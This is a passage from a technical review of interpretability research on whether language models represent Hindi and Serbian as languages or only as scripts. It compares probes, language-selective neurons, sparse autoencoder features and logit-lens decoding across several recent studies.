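If both experiments succeed, the script explanation is wrong, but the model may still represent Hindi only as a collection of familiar strings. Words such as *hai* ("is"), *kya* ("what") and *nahi* ("not") are very common in Hindi typed in Latin letters, and they appear many times in web text. A model trained on that text can learn them as surface patterns, just as it can learn है, क्या and नहीं. The two sets of words occur in similar contexts, and some web pages mix them, so training could lead the model to represent both with the same direction. A probe trained on one set would then work on the other, even if the direction responded only to a few dozen frequent words.

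Recognizing a language this way takes little knowledge of it. *Detect Language of Transliterated Texts* (2020) hypothesizes that people with enough exposure to a language can identify it by its characteristic sounds without understanding it. The paper proposes syllables as the written counterpart of those sounds in informally romanized text.

Changing the test text can show how far the signal extends. The researcher can delete the 50 most frequent Hindi words from the romanized sentences, then compare the result with deleting the same number of words at random, because shorter sentences are harder to identify. If accuracy drops much more when the frequent words are deleted, the probe's success would seem to depend on them. Replacing common spellings with rare ones tests whether the model recognizes the word or only its usual spelling. The researcher can also test the probe on romanized Marathi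 or Tamil. If it labels these as Hindi, it may be detecting Indian languages in general, or anything that isn't English.

None of these tests can fully rule out surface patterns, because identifying a language always depends on recognizing some of its words or sounds. A signal that persists with rare words and unusual spellings is better evidence that the model represents Hindi and English as languages than one that disappears when *hai* is removed.

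Successful transfer would also be compatible with the small overlap that Verma and colleagues found between the two forms of Hindi. They compared all the units associated with a language, whereas a linear probe needs only one shared direction. A model could process romanized Hindi mostly with separate units and still pass both experiments.

### How strongly each layer separates the scripts

The first experiment is more likely to fail in layers where the script signal is strong. Gurgurov and colleagues measured the strength of this signal in each layer, using their 900 pairs of native-script and romanized sentences from FLORES-200, in both Hindi and Arabic. They tested Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Aya-Expanse, a multilingual family from Cohere, with 8 and 32 billion. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of a sentence and computed three quantities.

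The first was the accuracy of a linear probe whose label was the script. The second was the cosine similarity between the native-script and romanized hidden states. The third was the Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside them. A common form is

$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_D - \mu_L \rVert^2}{\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_L^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of a group's hidden states around their mean, added up over all coordinates.

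In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy rose with depth from near chance to near perfect as the cosine similarity fell, and the Fisher ratio peaked in the later layers. In Aya-Expanse, the cosine similarity and the Fisher ratio followed much the same pattern, but the probe's accuracy was high across most layers. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this high accuracy to likely overfitting.

The script difference may grow in the late layers because those layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which is nearly always in the same script as the tokens before it. A script signal can exist even when the input contains no script. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models* (2026) changes the script of speech models' output by adding a direction to their activations, and those models take sound as input. Prompts that give a Hindi word in Devanagari and ask for it in Latin letters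 would show whether the late difference reflects the script of the input or of the output.

The chance-level accuracy in Llama's early layers is much harder to explain, because the tokens alone should be enough to identify the script. Verma and colleagues assumed this when they wrote that low overlap between the two forms is expected in early layers.

Of the three early-layer measures, only the probe's accuracy conflicts with this expectation. The cosine similarity can be high and the Fisher ratio low even when the two scripts are perfectly separable. Suppose the native-script sentences are centered on (10, 1) and the romanized ones on (10, −1), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The cosine similarity of the centers is 0.98 and the Fisher ratio is only 0.5, because the large first coordinate dominates both. A probe can ignore that coordinate and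 classify every sentence correctly with the second.

One possible cause is the scale of the hidden states, which are usually much smaller in early layers than in late ones. A program that fits a probe normally starts with all weights at zero and stops when progress slows. Suppose native-script sentences are at 0.03 along some coordinate and romanized ones are at 0.01. With a weight of 1, the constant *b* has to be close to −0.02. If the program stops while *b* is still 0, both outputs are positive, so every sentence gets the same label and accuracy is 50%. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, which makes errors in *b* matter more. Standardizing the coordinate would move the two groups to about 1 and −1 and remove this problem.

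Overfitting doesn't convincingly explain the high accuracy in Aya-Expanse. It lowers accuracy on new texts, so it could produce high scores only if Gurgurov and colleagues measured accuracy on the training texts. But then the low accuracy in Llama's early layers would be even more puzzling, because with only 1,800 texts per language, a linear probe without much regularization could fit almost any labels. A difference in scale might explain both results if Aya-Expanse's early layers have larger hidden states than Llama's, but this is a guess.

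The paper and its appendix don't specify the type of linear classifier, the split between training and test sentences, or any rescaling or regularization, so the low early accuracy remains unexplained. A quick check would be to repeat the measurement from the embeddings onward, with standardized hidden states and a split by sentence. If accuracy were then close to 100% from the start, the rise in the original curve would reflect how the probe was fitted rather than when the model begins to distinguish the scripts.

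## Whether internal features follow the script or the language

If a probe transfers from Devanagari to Latin letters, the two forms of Hindi share at least one direction, but they may share little else. Two studies from 2026 measured how many of a model's internal units respond to the same text in both of two scripts, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Verma and colleagues found that native-script and romanized Hindi activate mostly different language-associated units. Karne found that a Serbian sentence activates mostly the same features in Cyrillic and Latin letters, and that changing the script affects those features less than rewording the sentence does.

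### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Each layer of a model contains an MLP, whose hidden units are the model's neurons. A neuron is active on a token if its output is above zero. Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to pull these things apart. It converts a vector *h* into a long list of feature activations *z*, then reconstructs *h* from that list:

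$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training brings the reconstruction close to the original, while *f* sets all but a few entries of *z* to zero. In the SAEs that Verma and colleagues used for Llama models, *f* keeps the 32 largest entries. In the Gemma SAEs, each feature has its own threshold, and *f* sets entries below it to zero. The SAE for Llama 3.2 1B has about 131,000 features for vectors with 2,048 coordinates, so each feature can specialize. Ideally, the sentence किताब बहुत अच्छी है ("the book is very good") would activate one feature for books, another for praise and perhaps a third for Hindi.

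### Selecting units by language

To find language-associated units, Verma and colleagues used language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let *P<sub>jk</sub>* be the share of tokens in language *k* on which unit *j* is active. Dividing each of these rates by their sum over all languages gives proportions *p<sub>jk</sub>* that add up to 1, and

$$\text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k p_{jk}\ln p_{jk}$$

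The value is low if nearly all of a unit's activity falls in one language and high if the activity is spread evenly. Here are three invented units:

| Unit responds to | Hindi | Marathi | English | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Hindi words | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Devanagari letters | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Books, in any language | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.10 |

The Devanagari unit has a fairly low LAPE even though it doesn't distinguish Hindi from Marathi. The book unit has the highest LAPE possible with three languages, so LAPE would never select it, however useful it is for understanding the sentence.

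LAPE doesn't account for how often a unit is active overall. A neuron that fired on nine Hindi tokens and one English token in a million would score as very selective. Verma and colleagues therefore considered only neurons whose activation rate reached the 95th percentile of all rates in at least one language, and kept the most selective 1% of those. SAE features had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language and on at least 10% of that language's tokens. No topic comes up in 98% of sentences in a varied corpus, so this rule leaves mainly features for very common letters, endings and words, or for a language as a whole.

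*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) adapted LAPE to SAE features and found most language-specific features in the middle to late layers. These features identified languages about as well as fastText, a standard text classifier. Like a probe's accuracy, this result doesn't show whether the features respond to the language or to the way it is written.

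### Native-script and romanized Hindi

Verma and colleagues selected units separately for three versions of the same FLORES+ sentences in 11 languages: in native script, romanized with diacritics, and romanized without them. They used the ICU software library to romanize the text. They ran the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compared the sets of units by Jaccard similarity.

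For most languages, the similarity between the native-script and romanized sets was below 0.3. It averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. The romanized sets had almost no similarity to the English ones. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap for neurons rose to about 0.3 around the ninth of 16 layers, while the overlap for SAE features stayed low throughout. Shuffling the words changed the sets much less. Similarity was about 0.60 overall and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. The selected units therefore seem to respond mainly to individual words or tokens and hardly at all to grammar.

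Jaccard similarity can make an overlap look smaller than it is. If two sets of equal size share a fraction *s* of their units, their similarity is *s*/(2 − *s*). A value of 0.11 means they share 20% of their units, 0.25 means 40%, and 0.60 means 75%. "Largely disjoint" is a fair description of the sets in the smaller Llama model but less so of those in the larger one.

These results suggest that many of the selected language-associated units are probably tied to particular spellings, or to the tokens those spellings produce. They are evidence against the units following Hindi regardless of how it is written. Script alone doesn't explain the units either, because a detector for Latin letters would have been active on both romanized versions, which differ only in diacritics. The units for those two versions overlapped only slightly more than the units for native-script and romanized text.

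The selection method also contributes to the low overlap. Every language in the romanized runs was written in Latin letters, so a unit for Latin script would have been active for all of them and LAPE could not have selected it. In the native-script run, LAPE could select a Devanagari unit, since only Hindi and Marathi would activate it, but that unit would be missing from the romanized set.

Whether LAPE selects a neuron for Hindi depends on the other languages in the same run. Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens in either script. In the native-script run, it is almost never active for other languages, so LAPE selects it. In the romanized run, it is also active on 30% of Urdu and Marathi tokens, because many words now have similar spellings. Its entropy rises, so LAPE no longer selects it for Hindi, although its response to Hindi hasn't changed.

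The results for English show that this happens in practice. Romanization leaves English text unchanged, but Verma and colleagues report a group of neurons that LAPE selected for English in the native-script run and not in the romanized run. Those neurons must have dropped out because the text in the other languages changed. Some of the Hindi neurons may have dropped out for the same reason, and the Jaccard values can't show how many.

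### Do the units encode more than spelling?

Verma and colleagues also tested whether the units reflect linguistic structure, using lang2vec, a database that describes languages by their family, syntax and sounds. For each unit, they fitted a regression that predicts one such property from the unit's average activation in each language, then tested it on languages they had left out. Neurons that LAPE had selected in both native and romanized text gave the best predictions. Language family was predictable from early layers, while sound properties became predictable mainly in the deepest ones.

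The first result fits the idea that units shared between scripts capture something about the language itself. The early signal for language family is less convincing because family and script overlap. In the romanization experiment, Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages and the only ones written in Cyrillic, so a unit that just detects Cyrillic would predict "Slavic" perfectly. Each unit's score is also its best result among many properties, and with so few languages some properties will fit by chance.

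The overlap might also be low because the models don't understand romanized text. To check this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate sentences into English after seeing eight examples. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which compares a translation with a reference using another model's hidden states.

| Score from native / romanized text | Hindi | Urdu | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
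| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.60 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.72 |

They conclude that the larger models understand romanized text but process it with separate units. The Russian results support this well, since Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B translated Russian almost equally well in both scripts. The evidence for Hindi is weaker because most of the detailed analyses are of Llama-3.2-1B, which scored only 0.14 on romanized Hindi and may barely have understood it. The overlap in units between scripts was also larger in Llama-3-8B, which translated romanized text better. Learning to read romanized text may lead a model to share more units between scripts, but a comparison of two models can't establish that.

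The Urdu scores suggest that the quality of the romanization matters too. Everyday Hindi and Urdu are nearly the same language, but Llama-3-8B scored less than half as high on romanized Urdu as on romanized Hindi. One likely reason is that Urdu spelling omits most short vowels, so converting کتاب letter by letter gives something like *ktab* instead of *kitaab*.

### What the ablations support

According to the paper's abstract, a model's output is most sensitive to units that don't depend on surface form. To test this, Verma and colleagues changed the values of selected neurons and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A perplexity ratio above 1 means the change made predictions worse. They used 100 sentences per language and repeated each test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

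For the word-order groups, they set the neurons to zero. For the script groups, they replaced the neurons' values on Hindi text with their averages on English text, and did the reverse for English. These are the ratios for Hindi:

| Neurons changed | Llama-3.2-1B | Random neurons | Llama-3-8B | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in normal and shuffled text | 2.79 | 1.06 | 4.35 | 1.02 |
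| Selected only in normal text | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| Selected in native and romanized text | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Selected only in native-script text | 0.31 | 0.97 | 7.74 | 0.95 |

The word-order results agree with the abstract. Removing neurons that LAPE selected in both normal and shuffled text had a far larger effect than removing random ones. Without them, the smaller model sometimes mixed two scripts within a word, such as किरायedारों for किरायेदारों ("tenants"). In Llama-3-8B, however, removing the corresponding English neurons slightly lowered perplexity, to 0.93 of its original value.

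The script results contradict the abstract. Changing the neurons shared between scripts had little effect, while changing those selected only for native-script Hindi had a very large effect. According to the paper's appendix, representations not tied to script are not causally important for generation. The abstract's claim therefore fits neurons that are insensitive to word order, but in these two models it does not fit neurons that are insensitive to script. The mixed-script words suggest that neurons insensitive to word order help keep spelling consistent, so they may depend heavily on surface form.

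Group size may also explain part of the pattern. If the sets have equal sizes, a similarity of 0.60 under shuffling means that three times as many neurons are shared as are specific to normal text. A similarity of 0.11 under romanization means that four times as many are specific to native script as are shared. The larger group would then have had the larger effect in both experiments. The random controls match each group in size, so they show that its effect is more than random damage, but comparing the two groups with each other would require changing the same number of neurons in each.

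The perplexity ratio of 0.31 also needs an explanation, because it means that interfering with Hindi neurons appeared to improve the model's predictions. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model switching to English, which is easier for it to predict. Switching to English would lower perplexity measured on text the model generated, but not perplexity measured on the original Hindi sentences. In Llama-3-8B, the same intervention raised perplexity almost eightfold.

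The absolute perplexities are also surprising. For English in Llama-3.2-1B, the paper reports perplexity increases of 272 (a ratio of 1.116) and 1,177 (a ratio of 1.498). Both imply a perplexity of about 2,350 before the intervention, but a working model of this size should be well below 100 on ordinary English prose. The measurement was probably unusual in some way, so the sizes of the effects are unreliable even where their direction is plausible.

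The results for Gemma-2-2B are inconclusive. Zeroing one set of random neurons reduced its English perplexity to 0.31 times the original, while zeroing another raised its Hindi perplexity to 2.56 times the original. Because these controls are so unstable, the word-order results are hard to interpret. In the script experiment, changing the shared neurons multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.23, compared with 1.04 for random neurons, which is the opposite of the pattern in the Llama models.

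### Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters

Karne's Serbian study compared all the SAE features active at the last token of each sentence, rather than only units selected by language. It used SAEs with 65,536 features in three or four layers of each of five Gemma 3 models. Averaged over the 30 sentences, the Jaccard similarity between sets of active features was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts.

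| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, different scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both in Latin letters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated, both in Serbian Latin | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, Serbian Latin and Cyrillic | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated, Serbian Latin and English | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

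In the two smallest models, changing the script made more difference than paraphrasing a Latin-script sentence, but in models with 4 billion or more parameters it made less. A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other had an average similarity of 0.47. Karne argues that such pairs rarely occur together in training data, so the models are unlikely to have learned this similarity by memorizing texts that appear in both scripts.

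Most of this overlap probably comes from the sentences' shared meaning, so it doesn't show whether the model represents Serbian as a language. The unrelated pairs are more informative because they share no content. In the largest model, unrelated Serbian sentences had a similarity of 0.21, whether or not they were in the same script. Unrelated sentences in English and Latin-script Serbian had a similarity of only 0.16, even though they share a script. Features that respond to Serbian in either script would produce this pattern, but so would features that respond to any Slavic language or to anything that isn't English. The difference is also small and comes from only 30 pairs.

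Using the last token makes the result harder to interpret. Serbian sentences usually end with the same full stop in both scripts, so the last token is often identical, and features that respond to the full stop count as shared. These features can't explain the difference between 0.58 and 0.28, because unrelated sentences end with the same full stop too. But features that respond to Cyrillic letters may be active only on the words, in which case the comparison misses them.

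In a follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) examined every layer of Gemma-3-27B using 300 FLORES+ sentences. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected 29.3% of the Serbian ones. The earlier study used Google Translate and a language model to check its results, so some of its sentences may have been awkward too.

| What differs between the texts | Jaccard similarity |
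|---|---|
| Script (Serbian Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording (English sentence and paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording (English sentence and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

At one middle layer, a text activated about 22 features on average, so a similarity of 0.73 means that about 19 are the same in both scripts. The number of extra tokens that Cyrillic needed explained only about 3% of the sentence-to-sentence variation in overlap. The overlap between scripts fell sharply near the output, which fits the finding by Gurgurov and colleagues that native-script and romanized text are easiest to separate in late layers.

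The result is weaker in other settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between scripts was 0.48. When Karne averaged features over all tokens of a sentence instead of using only the last one, changing the script still had the smallest effect, but the values varied erratically from layer to layer. When Karne took the maximum over all tokens, nearly everything overlapped. Only the last token's features clearly separated related texts from unrelated ones, so the high overlap is better established for the end of a sentence than for its words.

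### A feature's label can hide its script

The follow-up mainly tested the labels that researchers use to interpret SAE features. A language model usually writes these labels after reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Karne took features with labels about content, such as "Olympic athletes", that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and checked whether they were also active on the Serbian translation.

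| Layer | English paraphrase missed | Russian original missed | Serbian Latin missed | Serbian Cyrillic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In the late layer, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as the same sentences in Latin letters. Karne suggests this is because the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. But some of the misses may be due to the label. In a manual check of 60 misses, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the concept in only 58%.

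If all the texts that most strongly activate a feature labeled "Hindi" are in Devanagari, the feature could be responding to Hindi, to Devanagari or to a few frequent Hindi words. A researcher can find out which by testing it on romanized Hindi and on Marathi.

### How both results can hold

A made-up example shows how the same model could produce both results. Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 20 features in each script. Fifteen respond to its content in any language, one responds to Hindi in either script, and four respond to particular spellings and differ between the scripts. Karne's method would count 16 shared features out of 24 in total, a similarity of 0.67. LAPE would exclude the 15 content features, leaving five in each script. That makes nine features in total, one of them shared, so the similarity would be 0.11, the same as the average in Llama-3.2-1B.

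The two results are therefore compatible. Karne's result is evidence that a model can represent much of a sentence's meaning independently of script. Verma and colleagues studied the units that distinguish languages, which are more relevant to a language-identification probe. However, their method of selecting those units tends to underestimate how much the scripts share.

Other differences between the studies may matter as well:

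| | Verma and colleagues | Karne |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | All | Last one only |
| Part of the model | MLP | Hidden state after a layer |
| Comparison | Units selected for a whole language | Features active on two sentences |
| Source of the second script | Conversion by ICU | Everyday Serbian usage |
| Main models | Llama 3 and Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 |

Karne objects that romanization changes how natural a text is as well as its script, because romanized text is rare in training data. This is a fair criticism of ICU's output, but people also type Hindi in Latin letters, and models have been trained on some of that text. Unfamiliar spelling also can't easily explain the Russian results, because the larger models translated romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, and Verma and colleagues report that the overlap was still low. So how the units were selected probably explains much of the disagreement,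 although the difference in tokens could matter too.

Each study measured only one of the two kinds of overlap:

| | Units selected by LAPE | All active features |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, native and romanized | Mostly below 0.3 | Not measured |
| Serbian, Cyrillic and Latin | Not measured | 0.58 and 0.73 |

Filling in the two missing entries would show which explanation is right. All four measurements should use the same model, SAEs and tokens, and the romanized Hindi should include text that people typed by hand as well as ICU's version. If LAPE also selects mostly different units for the two Serbian scripts, its selection method explains the apparent conflict. If Serbian's selected units overlap strongly and Hindi's don't, the difference lies in the languages or in how much of each script the model has seen. If hand-typed Hindi overlaps with native-script Hindi much more than ICU's version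 does, artificial spelling is part of the problem.

A researcher can avoid the dependence on other languages by selecting the units once, on native-script text, and then measuring how often those units are active on other text. A Hindi unit should stay active on romanized Hindi and be mostly inactive on Marathi and on English in either script. A Devanagari unit should be active on Marathi and on English written in Devanagari, but not on romanized Hindi. A unit that responds only to particular Devanagari spellings of Hindi words should be mostly inactive on all of these texts.

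## Reading the language of a hidden state through the model's vocabulary

Probes and language-associated units both depend on labeled text, and the choice of text affects which differences they can detect. The main alternative, which doesn't require training a classifier, is to apply the model's own output layer to a hidden state from the middle of the network and check which language the predicted words belong to.

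### The logit lens

The output layer has a vector for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the last hidden state by each of these vectors to get a score (a logit) for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the same calculation to the hidden state *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* after an earlier layer *ℓ*:

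$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here *W<sub>U</sub>* contains the token vectors, one per row, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The calculation is possible because hidden states have the same number of coordinates in every layer. Each layer adds an update to the state it receives, so the logit lens is equivalent to setting all the remaining updates to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

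### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They used prompts with one obvious next word. In one prompt, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate *fleur*. The prompt contained no English, but intermediate layers predicted *flower* before the final layer correctly predicted 花.

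The same pattern appeared on average across 353 translation prompts. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the predictions were close to uniform over the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. English words dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese words after that.

Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model saw so much English in training. They do not think the model translates into English and back, because until about layer 70 the hidden states pointed mostly in directions that have little effect on the output scores.

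Tokenization may also affect whether English rises first. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese and English probabilities rose together, while in most other languages English rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Since tokenizers usually split Hindi words, Hindi may be more like Russian in this respect.

Models trained on a different mix of languages show different patterns. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models of the same size on tasks with Japanese answers:

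| Model | Training text | Language decoded from intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2, with further training on 90% Japanese text | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

When LLM-jp answered in a language it had not been trained on, the intermediate language was more likely to be English for French answers and Japanese for Chinese answers.

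Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied whole sentences instead of single words. They checked whether the English equivalent of each word a model generated appeared in the decoded layers. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, the least multilingual of their four models, and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual. Nouns and verbs were the most likely to appear in English first.

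A decoded token in Latin letters is not necessarily English. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added up the probability of all Latin-script tokens and, separately, of function words that exist only in English. In prompts that went from English to Norwegian, Latin-script tokens had 94% of the probability by layer 19, while English function words peaked at 47% in layer 22 and fell to 3% by layer 33. The Latin-script total can't distinguish English from Norwegian or from romanized Hindi.

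### Romanized Hindi before Devanagari

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) looked for romanized text in hidden states. When Llama-2-7B translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, its final output was दरवाज़ा (*darwaza*). Between layers 20 and 29, the logit lens sometimes produced pieces of the romanized word, such as *aza* and *j*, before the Devanagari ones.

To measure how often this happens, Saji and colleagues romanized each target word with a program that imitates how people type. Then, for each of the last ten layers, they counted the generation steps in which a piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1. Romanized pieces appeared in six of the seven languages they measured, including Hindi, but not in Chinese. In most languages, the share of such steps was at most 1% for the first token of a word and up to about 20% for the last. Gurgurov and colleagues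 also found romanized forms when models converted words from one script to another.

At these rates, Hindi words pass through a romanized form only occasionally. Some of the increase toward the end of a word may also come from the counting rule. For the first token, a match had to be the beginning of the romanized word, but for the last token any ending counted, even a single letter such as the *i* of *rassi* ("rope"). Saji and colleagues chose their threshold to limit false matches. Counting pieces of a different Hindi word in the same layers would show how many false matches remain.

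The result is some evidence against the script explanation. *Darwaza* is the Hindi word for "door" in Latin letters, so a hidden state that favors pieces of it contains information about a Hindi word in a form that doesn't depend on Devanagari. But that information concerns the word the model is about to write, in a prompt that asks for Hindi. A language-identification probe classifies text the model has already read, and it could still rely on the script of that text. Romanized output also can't distinguish Hindi from Urdu, which uses the same word for "door".

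Saji and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the script of the input matters. They used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. First, they had Gemma-2-9B translate a Hindi word, written in either Devanagari or Latin letters, into Italian. They then copied the word's hidden states into a run where the model was asked to translate a different word from Malayalam into Italian, and measured the probability that it would give the Hindi word's translation instead. The results for the two scripts were almost identical.

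The model therefore extracted much the same meaning from either spelling, at least for simple words. Because the answer was in Italian both times, the experiment doesn't show whether the model also represented both spellings as Hindi. The result is compatible with the small overlap between language-associated units that Verma and colleagues found, as are Karne's results for Serbian.

### The tuned lens

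The logit lens assumes that a direction in activation space means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. Belrose and colleagues found that this assumption often fails. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the small model OPT-125M, the most likely decoded token was often the input token itself. Decoding Hindi from such a layer would show only that the model had just read Hindi.

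Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction to the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix *A<sub>ℓ</sub>* and vector *b<sub>ℓ</sub>*. Training adjusts these, but not the model, to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output. The corrected predictions are much closer to that output than those of the logit lens.

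The tuned lens is a poor tool for detecting an intermediate language because it is trained to match the model's final output. If that output is Hindi, training rewards a correction that turns any English-like state into a Hindi prediction. Wendler et al. and Saji et al. both avoided the tuned lens for this reason.

Panchal, Varshney and colleagues (2026) show in *Indic-TunedLens* how much the correction can matter. They decoded the hidden states of Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages, on a Hindi exam question. A standard tuned lens produced mostly English tokens in intermediate layers, while one they trained on ten Indian languages and English increasingly produced Hindi tokens.

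They conclude that the standard lens is badly aligned with Indian languages. That may be true, but the Hindi tokens are weak evidence that the intermediate states were Hindi. The vector *b<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the same for every text, so training on mostly Indian text can adjust it to raise the scores of Indian-script tokens regardless of what the hidden state contains. Even with the new lens, the top token in the middle layers matched the model's final prediction only about 3% to 6% of the time for Indian languages.

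### How a state can be close to Hindi and decode to English

A hidden state can lie among the states of Hindi text and still decode to an English word. Suppose a model's hidden states have three coordinates. The first represents the input language, the second represents the concept of a book, and the third represents the language the model is about to write in. Hindi states are centered on (2, 0, 0) and English states on (−2, 0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in every coordinate. The output vectors are (0, 2, 0) for *book* and (0, 1, 2) for किताब.

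Partway through a Hindi sentence that is about to mention a book, the hidden state is (2, 2, 0). Its squared distance is 4 from the Hindi center and 20 from the English one. With equal amounts of each language, the log-odds in favor of Hindi are (20 − 4) / (2 · 2²) = 2, which is a probability of 0.88. We decode the same state by multiplying it by the two output vectors, leaving out the rescaling step. *Book* scores 4 and किताब scores 2, so the probability of the English word is also 0.88.

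| Hidden state | Probability of Hindi from position | Probability of किताब from decoding |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0), middle layer | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (2, 2, 2), late layer | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The first coordinate has no effect on the decoded word because it is zero in both output vectors. A later layer can still use it to raise the third coordinate, which changes the prediction to किताब. The decoded word is at first *book* because its vector has a larger concept coordinate. Wendler and colleagues explain the English words in Llama-2 the same way.

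### Comparing the methods on the same states

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut tested whether this kind of disagreement occurs in real models. They studied up to 12 models and 27 languages, including Hindi, Marathi and Urdu. The models ranged from GPT-2, trained mainly on English, to the highly multilingual Apertus-8B.

Their geometric method, a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), fits one bell-shaped cluster per language in each layer, using at most 100 prompts per language. If every language is equally likely beforehand, the probability of language *k* is

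$$q(k) = \frac{N(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}{\sum_j N(h;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}$$

where *N* is the height of a cluster's bell curve at *h*, *μ<sub>k</sub>* its center and Σ<sub>k</sub> its spread.

The decoding method depended on the task. When the answer was a known word, they added up, for each language, the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word in that language. For ordinary text, they generated short continuations from an intermediate layer, using either the logit lens or a tuned lens, and then used a separate classifier to identify the language of those continuations.

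They compared the results with four measures. Entropy is calculated as in LAPE, but from the probabilities *q*(*k*), so a high value means a mix of languages. Dominance is the probability of the top language. The pivot rate is the share of prompts whose top language differs from the prompt's own, and agreement is the share for which two methods choose the same top language. Here is an invented result for one Hindi prompt:

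| | Hindi | Marathi | English | Entropy | Dominance | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.7 | No |
| Logit lens | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 | Yes, to English |

The two methods disagree on this prompt, even though their entropy and dominance are similar.

Bayazit and colleagues reproduced the English pattern in Llama-2 on prompts with known answers. It was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens assigned English far more probability than the GMM did. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, between the middle and the last quarter of the network. The tuned lens favored the language of the prompt, as expected from its training objective.

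The GMM did not simply return the prompt's language either. Its top language temporarily shifted to English in some layers of Aya-23, and in Apertus it often chose a wrong language, but almost never English. The subject of the questions and the set of candidate languages had only a modest effect.

Bayazit and colleagues also tested ten stages in the training of Apertus and OLMo-2, an English-centered model. In OLMo-2, the GMM had a clear top language from the earliest stage, after 210 billion tokens, while decoding took about another fifth of the training to settle. Agreement between the methods stayed low throughout training in both models.

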